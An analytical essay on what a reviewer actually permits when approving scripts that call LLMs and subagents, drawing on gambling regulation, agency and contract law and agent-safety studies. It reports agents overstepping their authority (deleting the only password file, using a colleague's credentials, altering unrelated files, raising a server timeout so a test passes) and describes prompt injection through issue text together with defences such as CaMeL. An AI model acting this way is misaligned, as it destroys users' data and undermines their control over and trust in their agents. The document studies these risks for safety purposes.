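A hash can fix every line of version A, but it can't fix the model's replies. Each LLM call leaves a gap in the program that a model fills during the run. This is a problem for premise 2, that the source settles what the program will do, and for premise 3, that a competent reviewer can tell what that is. Compare three ways in which the issue script could choose a label:

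```
1  label = "bug" if the title contains "crash", otherwise "question"
2  label = one of the four at random, each with probability 1/4
3  label = ask_model("Choose one: bug, feature, question, duplicate", issue text)
```

Line 1 is a fixed function, so anyone can work out an issue's label from its title. Line 2 picks a label at random, so nobody can predict the label on issue 137. But a reviewer can work out that about 50 of the 200 issues will be labeled "duplicate", and that the chance of all 200 getting that label is 1 in 4²⁰⁰.

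Line 3 also involves probabilities, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply to a given text. The source code doesn't contain these probabilities. The model computes them from the text using billions of internal numbers, which the provider often keeps private. Even someone who had those numbers would need to run the model on the exact text of issue 137 to find out how likely each label is.

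The model is part of the script's environment, like the setting that names a build folder. A reviewer can look up that setting and work out from the source what the script will do with it, but looking up the model's name doesn't let them work out the script's behavior in the same way.

### What regulators approve in a slot machine

Slot machines show that people can sensibly approve a program without knowing what it will do next. Under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026), a casino may not offer a machine for play until the state has approved it or ordered a trial. The machine's theoretical payout must be "a mathematically demonstrable percentage" of the money wagered, and at least 75% on every type of wager, but nobody approves the individual spins.

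Suppose a slot machine takes one dollar per spin and pays out nine dollars with probability 1/10. Regulators can calculate that it pays back 90% on average. If it then pays out on three spins in a row, a 1 in 1,000 chance, it's still doing what they approved. Similarly, whoever accepts line 2 of the label script has permitted any combination of labels, however odd.

Nevada also separates permission from assurance. The regulators' laboratory writes a report on how a new machine works, which must not include a position on whether to approve it. The manufacturer corrects the explanation if necessary and certifies it under penalty of perjury. The regulators decide only after this certification, and under the regulation their approval doesn't certify the machine's safety.

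A gaming machine's approval depends on its odds staying the same. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) requires a machine to use hashes to check that its programs match the approved copies, and to refuse to run any that don't. Its random selection must also pass a chi-squared test, which compares how often each outcome occurs with how often it should occur. Nothing outside the machine may influence the selection. *Gaming Device Control Programs*, from Ontario's regulator, AGCO, specifically rules out influence from the size of a bet, the style of play or the history of play.

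An LLM call can't meet that last condition, since the call is useful only because its reply depends on the text. In a public tracker, strangers write that text. It would be worth running version A on 1,000 old issues and counting the wrong labels, but this would only give the maintainer an error rate for those issues. Somebody could later write an issue designed to get the wrong label.

Nevada's rules for games in which the player's skill affects the outcome are a closer comparison, because the program alone doesn't determine how much the machine will pay back. These machines must compare their actual payback with the theoretical figure after every 10,000 games. If the two differ by more than 4% three times in a row, the machine must stop until someone resolves the problem. Regulators still approve the program in advance, but they also require this check on what it does in use.

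### Where the reply goes

Version A has too many possible results for a reviewer to consider one by one. With four possible labels for each of 200 issues, there are 4²⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10¹²⁰. If an issue can also stay unlabelled because the script ignores the model's answer, there are 5²⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁰. But the script can only label issues, so a reviewer can accept all the results at once.

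A program with only two possible results can be much worse. Suppose a script asks a model for one shell command, and the model will reply either with the command that runs the tests or with one that deletes the test data. The reviewer would need to know which. What matters is where the program sends the reply, and a reviewer can usually find that out from the source:

| Where the reply goes | What the reviewer can tell from the source | What could go wrong |
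| :- | :- | :- |
| To a person, as text | The program takes no further action on it | A wrong summary misleads the reader |
| Into a choice from a fixed set | Every effect the reply can have | The model makes the worst choice for every item |
| Into an argument for a tool | Which tool will run, but not on what | The right command deletes the wrong folder |
| Into code that the program executes | That some code will run | Anything the program has the right to do |
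| Into a subagent's tool calls | The subagent's first instruction and its tools | Anything the tools allow, in response to whatever the subagent finds |

The ranking is rough. Text for a person is at the top because the person decides what to do with it, but someone who pastes a suggested command straight into a shell is running that text as code.

Limiting a model to a fixed set of answers is only as safe as the worst answer in the set. If a script asks a model to answer "keep" or "delete" for each of 200 old branches, it could delete all 200. If the reviewer would not accept that result, the script needs a tighter limit, such as a maximum of ten deletions per run. Checks can also limit a tool's arguments, for example by refusing any path outside the "build-old" folder.

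A subagent is harder to review than generated code, although both can do anything their permissions allow. A program that receives code from a model can run it immediately with `eval`, or save it for someone to read first. A subagent chooses its commands one at a time, so there is no finished program to read before the work is done.

### The same script on Monday and Friday

A language model writes its reply in small pieces, usually picking each one at random, weighted by probability. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance is involved. Replies to the same request often differ even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable piece and should therefore give the same reply every time.

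Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's server handles requests from several customers in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. If two possible next pieces of text are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply continues from there. The label on issue 137 could therefore depend on how many other people were using the model at the time.

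In the lab's experiment, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different replies, according to the summary in *The Unseen Variable*. After the researchers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same. The lab's first version of this fix slowed the model by 61.5%, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the processors can also change the replies, especially from models that reason at length before answering.

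Repeatable replies would make tests more informative, but they wouldn't restore premise 3. A reviewer still couldn't tell from the source code what the model would reply, and a model that mislabeled issue 137 once would mislabel it every time.

Agents have more room to vary, because each step affects the next. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Consistency, where 1 means identical every time, was 0.87 for the order in which the models used their tools and 0.69 for the arguments they gave those tools. The score for arguments fell to 0.52 on deliberately vague tasks. The models ran at temperature 1 and date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may vary less.

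Yagubyan found that variation in tool arguments did not predict failure, since much of it was things like rewording a search query. That is reassuring for an agent with a separate tool for each job. But a subagent with a shell uses one tool for nearly everything, so running the tests and deleting a directory differ only in the argument.

A model can also behave consistently and be wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a study of 8,000 runs, reports 61 cases in which a model handled a hard question consistently, and in 52 of them its answer was wrong.

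Claude Code blocks clocks and random numbers in the orchestration script, so at least the script is repeatable. A script that needs a date has to receive it as an input. Repeatability matters when someone relaunches a run that stopped halfway. According to Anthropic, subagents that had finished return their saved results, up to the first one whose instruction has changed. That subagent and all later ones run again. If the script wrote the current time into its instructions, every relaunch would start from the beginning.

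So the repetition comes from a record of earlier results, and the subagents may behave differently if they run again. When the maintainer starts version B afresh on Friday, all 200 run again. Even within a single run, if a subagent stalls, it starts over from the same instruction without the history of its first attempt, but any files it had already changed stay changed.

### How often agents overstep

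Variation in what agents do matters mainly when they go beyond what the user wanted. Several recent studies have measured how often this happens on harmless requests.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, asked agents to tidy up a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, was the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four products tested deleted the passwords. Across 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs, agents went beyond the request in 10.8% of runs on average, and the rate ranged from 0.2% to 27.7% depending on the product and the model.

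The software around the model made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code with permission checks off, but in 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source product that tends to ask before continuing. Changing the model also had an effect. When Qu and colleagues replaced Sonnet 4.6 with MiniMax-M2.7 inside Claude Code, the rate fell to 11.8%.

A script's source may not specify which model will run, which is a problem for anyone who reviews a script and keeps it for later. In Claude Code, a workflow's subagents use the session's model unless something else assigns one. If an organisation has blocked the model a script specifies, Claude Code substitutes another. A maintainer who switches the session's model after the review can therefore get different subagents from an unchanged script, and a check of the script's hash would not detect the difference.

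Newer models overstep as well. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In one, a user asks for help with an error message and suggests looking at a forum, and the agent posts the user's code there. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The best combination of model and software, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 10.5%. Longer reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when they read planted malicious text (17.6%), so keeping attackers out would not stop the overstepping.

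Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, reasoning that being able to delete a file isn't permission to delete it. The same applies to version B. By accepting the words "tools: shell", the reviewer has agreed that the subagent should have a shell, but not to every command that a shell can run.

Checking the finished work doesn't reliably reveal these actions. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks, agents caused unauthorised side effects in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that coding agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases. A maintainer who checks only whether issue 137 is fixed could easily overlook a missing directory.

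Version B's instruction, "Try to fix this issue", is also a risky kind of instruction. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of each of 69 maintenance tasks, some precise and others vague. When the instruction named its target exactly, agents that took action did only what they should have in 67.9% of cases. When it said something like "the old one" and several things matched, this fell to 8.6%, and in 75.1% of cases the agents acted on something they shouldn't have. Agents were almost as likely to act when the instruction signalled that a mistake would be irreversible and affect a shared system.

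Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the model and software. The abstract's figure of 55.8–67.8% excludes runs in which the agent took no action. Most of the models were small, so stronger models might do better. The rate also varied with where the commands went. It was 14.4% on a group of tasks that includes labelling and closing issues, and 77.2% on tasks that change shared infrastructure.

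Researchers build these scenarios to contain a temptation, so the results don't show that one in five or ten of version B's subagents will misbehave. Qu and colleagues included a scenario only if a scripted reckless agent fell into more of its traps than a cautious one did. *SNARE* (2026) reports overstepping in 19.51% of its benign tasks, but it generated those tasks to provoke overstepping.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) came closer to ordinary use. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway, and had a model play the user and the computer for a few more turns. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 means no concern, the three models they tested averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten continuations scored 1. But these were still prepared situations, and despite the low averages, the behaviour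 Lim and Neo were looking for appeared in 1% to 94% of sessions, depending on the model and the situation. For example, when an agent's own password failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file, the agent used the colleague's in 1 to 6 sessions out of 100.

### The chance that at least one of 200 goes wrong

Suppose each of version B's 200 subagents has a 0.5% chance of doing something the maintainer wouldn't want, which is lower than almost every rate above. If the subagents are independent, the chance that none of them does so is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one unwanted act is about 63%.

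If each subagent had a 0.1% chance of doing something unwanted, a run with 200 subagents would have an 18% chance of at least one unwanted act. To keep that chance below 5%, the maintainer would need subagents that do something unwanted less than once in about 3,900 tasks. At a rate of 0.5% per subagent, a run with Claude Code's maximum of 1,000 subagents would have a 99% chance of at least one unwanted act.

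The subagents probably aren't independent, though, because they share a model, an instruction and a repository. Suppose that 2% of runs have a colleague's password in the repository, that each subagent in those runs has a 25% chance of using it, and that nothing can go wrong in other runs. The average risk per subagent is still 0.5%. But the chance that any subagent uses the password is now only about 2%, and when it happens, around 50 of them will. Lim and Neo's results suggest that shared circumstances like this matter a lot.

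Differences in risk between issues have the opposite effect, making a run more likely to go wrong. If 199 issues are harmless and the subagent working on issue 137 is certain to delete the test data, the average risk is again 0.5%, but every run will go wrong. If the subagents are independent and the average risk is 0.5%, the chance that a run goes wrong is at least 63%. In all of these cases, the expected number of unwanted acts per run is one.

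The maintainer can't tell from the source which of these cases applies. Someone who reads version B and does this arithmetic may know that something will probably go wrong but have no idea what.

### Limits that a reviewer can read

The easiest remedy is to write the limits down. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), agents took 143 actions outside the scope of the user's request, and nothing they had read expressly prohibited 132 of them. When the researchers added explicit rules about what was allowed, agents proposed no such actions in 384 reruns. The maintainer could add "Change only files in the folder src, and delete nothing" to version B's instruction, where a reviewer would see it immediately.

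This is promising, but 384 clean runs can't rule out a rate of up to about 0.8%, at which a run with 200 independent subagents would have roughly an 80% chance of at least one incident. Other results are more mixed. On 76 hand-picked scenarios, Qu and colleagues found that removing a statement of what the user had agreed to raised Claude Code's rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. In the larger, randomised set, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. When Lim and Neo used a project's instruction file to tell three models not to bypass file protections, two stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 continued.

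The limited view left open whether instructions count as limits. These results favour treating instructions as evidence of what the reviewer permitted, and enforced rules as the only dependable way to restrict what happens. If Kimi K3 ignores an instruction to "delete nothing", the deletion is clearly unauthorised, but the data is still lost.

A *schema* is an enforced limit on the form of a reply. For version A, it could require a single field called "label" containing one of the four words. Claude Code lets a script attach a schema to a subagent, checks the subagent's answer against it, and ends the call with an error after five failed attempts. The script can then rely on getting one of the four words or an error. However, an issue that fits none of the labels will get a wrong one or none at all.

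However, schemas limit only what a subagent returns. Suppose version B required each subagent to return either "fixed" or "not fixed". The subagent on issue 137 could delete the test data, return "fixed" and still satisfy the schema. To limit what the subagent does, the script's author would also have to limit its tools.

A script can also mix a stranger's text into the instructions it sends. Version B combines "Try to fix this issue" with the text of an issue, and a stranger could write an issue that includes "First delete the test data". If Claude Code treated the combined instruction as the user's request, it would treat the stranger's words as the user's too. That is a good reason for auto mode's rule that a script's instructions don't count as a request from the user. But the rule also applies to the user's own words when a script sends them, which may lead to some unnecessary refusals.

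The permissions that apply to subagents have been less clear. In June 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows use Incorrect Permissions* reported that workflow subagents inherited the session's permission mode, although the documentation said they always ran in accept edits mode. The documentation now says that they follow the user's permission rules and get their mode from Claude Code's general rules for subagents.

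### Fixing the plan before reading the issues

Another approach is to settle the sequence of actions before any model reads text from strangers. For version B, the plan for each issue could be:

1. Give the issue and one named source file to a model that has no tools.
2. Replace the file with the model's new version.
3. Run the tests in a disposable copy of the project.
4. Open a pull request.

A stranger's issue can influence what the model writes into the file, but it can't add a fifth step. The reviewer can read all four steps in the source, which is a big improvement on "Try to fix this issue". The disposable copy is essential because the tests run code that the model has just written, and that code could delete things. The plan can't handle many issues, because somebody has to know in advance which file to change.

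Debenedetti and colleagues took this idea further in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced a system called CaMeL. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a document to a colleague whose address is in a file of meeting notes. In CaMeL, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that opens the notes, finds the address and sends the document. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and extracts the address. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where every value came from. Before sending the document, it checks a policy, for example that the recipient already has the right to read it. If someone has tampered with the notes, the second model may extract the wrong address, but the tampering can't change the program, and the policy can stop the document from going to a stranger.

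CaMeL greatly strengthens premise 3. A reviewer who reads the short program can see every tool it may use and which values come from unchecked text. The reviewer still can't see the values themselves, so much depends on policies that somebody has to write and maintain. If the user asks only for a summary of the notes, tampering can still make the summary wrong.

In the revised version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of jobs such as handling email and making bank payments, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. A loss of seven percentage points seems acceptable for this kind of office work. The loss would probably be larger for fixing bugs, because a programmer often can't decide what to do next until they have seen what the last command printed.

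## How far a permission reaches beyond what was foreseen

According to premise 5, anyone who accepts a program knowing what it will do permits what it does. But a person can know what a program does under one description and not under another.

Suppose a student asks an agent for a script that tidies a folder of old drafts by deleting every file nobody has opened for a year. The student reads the script, understands it and approves it. The folder also holds the only copy of the student's thesis, which the student finished 14 months ago, has not opened since and has forgotten is there. The script that tidies the folder is therefore also the script that deletes the thesis. Did the student approve "the script that deletes my thesis"?

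### Approving something under a description

Philosophers of action have studied a similar question about intention. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who works a pump to fill a house's water tank. Somebody has poisoned the water, so the man is also poisoning the household. If he doesn't know about the poison, he is pumping intentionally but isn't intentionally poisoning anyone. In Donald Davidson's 1963 example, a person flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a prowler outside. Davidson counts this as one action with several descriptions, and the person intended it under only some of them.

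Approval seems to work the same way. The student approved the script that deletes the thesis in the sense that they approved that file, but we can't infer anything from this about what they agreed to. Premise 5 is tempting partly because it's easy to treat "approved the file" as if it meant "agreed to everything the file does".

Permission, unlike intention, is something people communicate, so its scope also depends on what others can reasonably take it to cover. Suppose the student tells a flatmate, "You can delete anything in old-drafts that's over a year old." If the flatmate deletes all those files without looking, the student has allowed it, even if the thesis is lost. But if the flatmate notices the thesis and deletes it anyway, the student hasn't allowed that, because anyone would realise the student didn't mean to include it. A subagent that opens the files might also notice the thesis,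 though a fixed script can't.

### Permissions that leave out the details

If permission covered only what someone had foreseen, it would cover almost nothing. The student didn't foresee each file's name or the order in which the script would delete the files. The broad view is appealing in large part because nobody who gives permission foresees everything.

A textbook on Open Casebook, a site for free legal teaching materials, gives the example of a brake repair. If you ask someone to repair your brakes, you don't need to separately authorise them to use a half-inch socket or turn it anticlockwise. At the other extreme, you haven't authorised them to open a laboratory and develop new braking technology. Ordering the necessary parts is somewhere in between.

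A permission can safely leave out only details that wouldn't have changed the decision. The student wouldn't have cared that one file was called "draft7-final2", but would have cared about the thesis. Lawyers call a fact *material* if it would have changed the decision.

People can also give very open permissions on purpose. If the student says, "Delete whatever is in there, I don't want to know", that permission covers the thesis too. The broad view is therefore right about some approvals, because someone can knowingly accept "whatever it does". But it would be strange to interpret every "Yes, run it" that way, especially when the user has seen only a list of phases such as "Attempt fixes".

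A maintainer who does the arithmetic for version B may know that at least one of 200 subagents will probably do something unwanted, but knowing this isn't the same as permitting it either. Suppose a patient agrees to an operation with a 1% risk of nerve damage. If the damage happens despite proper care, the surgeon hasn't gone beyond the patient's consent. But the consent doesn't allow the surgeon to cut the nerve deliberately because it is quicker. Similarly, the maintainer may have accepted the risk that a subagent deletes the test data without permitting any subagent to delete it.

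This distinction affects what people do next, even if nobody can blame a subagent for exceeding its permission. If the deletion was permitted, there is nothing to correct, and a colleague could rely on the same approval tomorrow. If the maintainer only accepted a risk, the deletion is a failure that someone should report and try to keep from happening again.

### What a human representative may do

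The law of agency deals with people who act on behalf of others, such as employees and brokers. The person who gives the authority is the "principal" and the person who acts is the "agent", though "representative" avoids confusion with AI agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the main American rules. A restatement summarizes case law, and courts often follow it although it isn't binding.

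Under these rules, a representative has *actual authority* if, when they act, they reasonably believe from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants them to act that way. A passage of the Restatement, reproduced by Open Casebook, extends this authority to acts that the principal designated or implied, and to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Because the limit depends on what the representative reasonably understands, the authority can cover the socket even if the principal didn't foresee it, but a mechanic couldn't reasonably believe that it covers the laboratory.

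Authority can also end without anyone withdrawing it, when circumstances change so much that the representative should realise the principal would no longer agree. A human assistant told to delete "build-old" would lose the authority to do so on discovering that it now held the only copy of the test data. A fixed script would delete "build-old" anyway, because it doesn't check what is inside.

A different rule applies when the representative has a conflict of interest, such as wanting to buy the principal's property. The principal can consent to this, but the representative must first disclose all the material facts they know or should know, unless the principal has indicated that they already know these facts or don't want to know them. Even if the principal doesn't want to know the facts, their consent must concern a specific act, or a type of act that one could reasonably expect in the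 ordinary course of the relationship.

Code review doesn't usually involve a conflict of interest, but the comparison is useful because the consent depends on information the representative supplies. When Claude both writes and describes a workflow, the user relies on that description in much the same way. An approval based on "Attempt fixes" is weak evidence of consent to a deletion if the description didn't mention that subagents would have a shell on the machine with the only copy of the data.

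A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. Under the Restatement, a ratification doesn't bind a principal who didn't know that they were missing material facts. Suppose the maintainer sees that version B has fixed issue 137 and merges the fix without noticing that a directory has disappeared. Merging the fix wouldn't ratify the deletion. A principal who knows that they are missing material facts can still choose to ratify, and a court may then hold them to it.

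This last rule suggests a middle position on the gap between premises 3 and 5, which a defender of the argument fills by treating reviewers who could have known as if they did know. A reviewer who knowingly approves 400 unread lines is like the principal who chooses not to find out, but a reviewer who reads carefully and still misses the password in the log is not.

The law of agency governs relationships between persons, so it is only an analogy for AI agents. But it can help someone who holds the limited view decide whether instructions count as limits. They can ask what a competent contractor, given the same shell, would understand by "Try to fix this issue". That instruction clearly covers editing the faulty function and clearly doesn't cover deleting unrelated data. However, this standard gives no precise answer in advance, and reasonable contractors will disagree about some cases.

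### A trade at 250 times the market price

A similar question has come up in contract law, because trading programs make agreements that neither side has seen. The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) decided by a majority.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency trading platform. B2C2, a trading firm, traded there using its own program. B2C2's programmer, Boonen, had set the program to offer ether at 10 bitcoin per ether if the platform's list of orders was empty or abnormally thin. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In April 2017, because Quoine had failed to update parts of its system, the list emptied and the platform began automatically buying ether for some customers whose positions it had forcibly closed. It bought at the best price available, which was B2C2's. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms described filled orders as irreversible,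 and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void or could be cancelled because the buyers had made a mistake. Under the relevant doctrine, that depends partly on whether the seller knew, or should have known, about the mistake. No one at B2C2, the seller, knew of the trades before they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew. It considered the whole period from the writing of the program until the contracts were formed, because someone might discover a problem later and leave the program running to exploit it.

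The court asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept such an offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. It didn't expect programmers to be "prophets". The majority ruled against Quoine. It found that Boonen wasn't acting to take advantage of a buyer's mistake, and held that the buyers' mistake was about how the platform would work, not about a term of the contract.

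This gives the broad view some support, because the contracts stood even though the traders hadn't foreseen the trades or their prices. Quoine had urged the court to imagine both sides meeting on a trading floor just before the deal, knowing what had happened. The majority rejected this exercise as artificial, since the parties had chosen a way of trading that gave them no "last look" at the terms.

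However, the majority described the traders as content to abide by what their algorithms did, at least within the "ambit of their programmed parameters", which is close to the limited view. The majority was also explicitly reasoning about *deterministic* programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. Boonen had typed in the price of 10 bitcoin himself, but no person typed in a subagent's command to delete the test data.

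Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have allowed the trades to be undone. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the circumstances, and concluded that such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong. His approach and the majority's both concern whether one party can hold another to a bargain. Someone can be bound by an outcome they never permitted if the other side was entitled to rely on it.

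The majority drew on an earlier English case about insurance software. Insurers had set the conditions under which the software could quote a price and issue a policy, and the court held that they were bound by policies they didn't yet know existed. This resembles version A, where the maintainer hasn't seen the label on issue 137 but has seen the rule that limits it.

### The UN's rules for unexpected actions

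In July 2024, the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted a *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template that countries can enact with or without changes. It covers both deterministic systems and those whose outputs vary, so it applies to cases that the Singapore judgment didn't cover. The commission published the text with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025).

Suppose a company uses an AI system to buy office equipment, and the system orders 10,000 monitors instead of 10. Under Article 7, the order is *attributed* to the company as the user of the system, unless the two sides have agreed on another procedure. The company can't avoid this merely because the result was unexpected or because nobody there knew about the individual steps.

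Attribution only identifies the person behind the action and rules out treating the system as an independent actor. According to the guide, other law determines liability and the consequences of a mistake. Article 7 therefore does not prove that the company permitted the order.

Article 8, which countries may leave out, deals with unexpected actions directly. The supplier can't rely on the order if two conditions hold:

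- The company could not reasonably have expected it.
- The supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the company didn't expect it.

If the company has bought 10 monitors every year for a decade, the supplier should probably call before sending 10,000. If the supplier has no reason to suspect an error, the company bears the risk, because the guide's starting principle is that whoever uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of its output.

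The test in the first condition is what the company could *reasonably* have expected. Information about the system's design may be relevant, but according to the guide, a user may not readily understand it. That approach makes sense for source code too, because a reviewer who had the text may still have been unable to predict what a model would do with an issue written three weeks later.

The drafters considered a rule on how to establish a user's state of mind, for example from how someone programmed the system and the circumstances in which they started it, but left the matter to judges. The parties can also make their own arrangements, and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting contract terms for that purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which isn't yet an official position of the European Law Institute.

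A maintainer and an open-source contributor rarely have a contract of this kind, and deleting a directory isn't an offer that anyone accepts. But whose action it was, what that person could have expected and who bears the loss are still separate questions.

### Answering for what nobody allowed

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking flights after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. The airline's actual policy, published on another page of its website, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare, applied for a refund and didn't get it.

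In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

There is no sign that anyone at Air Canada had approved this reply or known about it in advance. The airline still had to pay damages, because the tribunal found that it had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Air Canada therefore didn't lose simply because the chatbot was its own, and a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence.

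Employers can be liable on a broader basis. According to the American Law Institute, an employer answers for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of employment, and an act is outside that scope only if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve the employer at all. An employer can therefore be responsible for an act it expressly prohibited, such as a delivery driver's speeding to finish the round on time.

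According to its current documentation, the Linux kernel project no longer asks contributors to tag AI-assisted patches, but submitters must still review the code and answer for it. Earlier in 2026, the project had asked in its documentation for an "Assisted-by" tag on these patches. By the seventh release candidate of Linux 7.3, only about 10% of 18,533 changes had one, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), although developers were thought to use AI much more widely. Torvalds, who leads the project, argued that what matters is whether developers understand their code, whatever tools they use.

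The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* adds that contributors must understand, and be able to defend, everything they submit. Whoever answers for the code should therefore also know what it does. This comes close to making premise 3 a requirement, though contributors may not follow it. Even a submitter who fully understands a patch hasn't thereby permitted whatever it does on someone else's computer.

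The kernel's instructions for AI assistants also separate writing from acting. An assistant may find a bug, write a fix and test it, but only a person may send the report, and only after reviewing the result.

### Approving a range of later changes

Some approvals are meant to cover future changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software that uses AI. Manufacturers normally need a new authorisation before making a significant change, which is awkward if they want to retrain a model every few months. A 2022 law lets them include a *predetermined change control plan* in their application. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes made according to it don't need a new application.

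The FDA's 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan contain a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the plan for software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the new version finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. A version that finds 93% fails the protocol, so the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Looking for tumours as well would be outside the device's authorised use, so the manufacturer would need to go back to the FDA to add it.

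Here the regulator permits versions it has never seen, and can do so responsibly because it has seen the range and the test. This is more flexible than tying approval to a hash, where approval lapses after any edit, and much safer than tying it to a name. A team could likewise approve the version A script for use with any model that labels at least 95% of 500 old issues correctly. Switching models would then require a test but not another review.

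Such a plan would be harder to write for version B. The maintainer could require a new model to fix a certain number of old issues in a test environment, but would also need to test for things it shouldn't do, and that list has no obvious end. The FDA's plans also depend on a manufacturer with records, legal duties and a regulator that can inspect it, and a person who changes the model in a settings menu has none of these.

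### Six cases

The three views of what a reviewer permits give different answers in the following cases. In each, the reviewer read the whole source and allowed it to run.

| Case | Broad view | Limited view | Separate view |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A script deletes the folder it names | Permitted | Permitted | Needs its own check if the folder might hold anything important |
| An empty variable makes the script delete more | Permitted | Not permitted | Needs its own check |
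| Version A mislabels an issue | Permitted | Permitted | Probably too minor to need its own check |
| A version B subagent edits the deployment settings to make a test pass | Permitted | Not permitted, unless the issue calls for it | Needs its own check |
| Someone reruns a saved script after the model has changed | Permitted | Permitted within the limits the reviewer saw | Depends on the effects of the new run |
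| A subagent writes and runs a second script that nobody read | Permitted | Permitted only within limits that also bind the second script | Consequential effects need their own check |

If a script contains the line "delete build-old", a reviewer who accepts it has permitted the deletion of build-old, and what happened matches the description the reviewer approved. The limited view seems too generous only if whoever starts the script knows that build-old now contains the test data. In that case, agency law gives a better answer, because a person who knows this should realise that the reviewer would no longer agree.

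**The empty variable.** In the Steam bug, the broad view implies that the loss of a customer's files was permitted, unless its supporters say that starting the script in an unusual way isn't running it "as intended". But a user who starts a program from inside its own folder is doing nothing wrong, and supporters would need a similar excuse for every bug. Agency law supports the limited view here, because deleting everything else isn't incidental to deleting one program's folder the way turning a bolt is incidental to repairing brakes. The reviewer may still deserve blame for missing the bug, since the line was visible in the code.

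The wrong label, like a loss on an approved slot machine, is a kind of outcome the reviewer accepted. Someone should correct it, which is easy, but nobody exceeded a permission.

The deployment settings control how the project runs on its live servers. Suppose a test fails because a service takes 12 seconds to answer and the settings allow 10. The subagent raises the limit to 60 seconds, and the test passes. After the next release, customers may wait a minute for an error message.

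The edit serves the purpose of fixing the issue, so supporters of the broad view can reasonably compare it to ordering brake parts. But a competent contractor would probably ask before changing how live servers behave just to get a test to pass. If issue 137 reads "The 10-second limit is too short, please raise it to 60", however, the maintainer asked for exactly this edit. So whether the reviewer permitted the edit depends on an issue that may not have existed at the time of the review. This is a serious weakness in any view that tries to determine everything the reviewer permitted from the source code alone.

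If the model changes, version A's limit of four labels still holds, so the permission still applies. The earlier assurance doesn't, because an error rate measured on the old model is little evidence of how the new one will perform. If the person rerunning the script has already seen the new model label every issue "duplicate", they should stop and ask, much as the Singapore court was willing to consider what someone learned after writing a program. For version B, a new model can behave in new ways, and the source didn't limit even the old model's behaviour. Supporters of the broad view can correctly say that the source hasn't changed, but that doesn't help much when so little of the behaviour came from the source.

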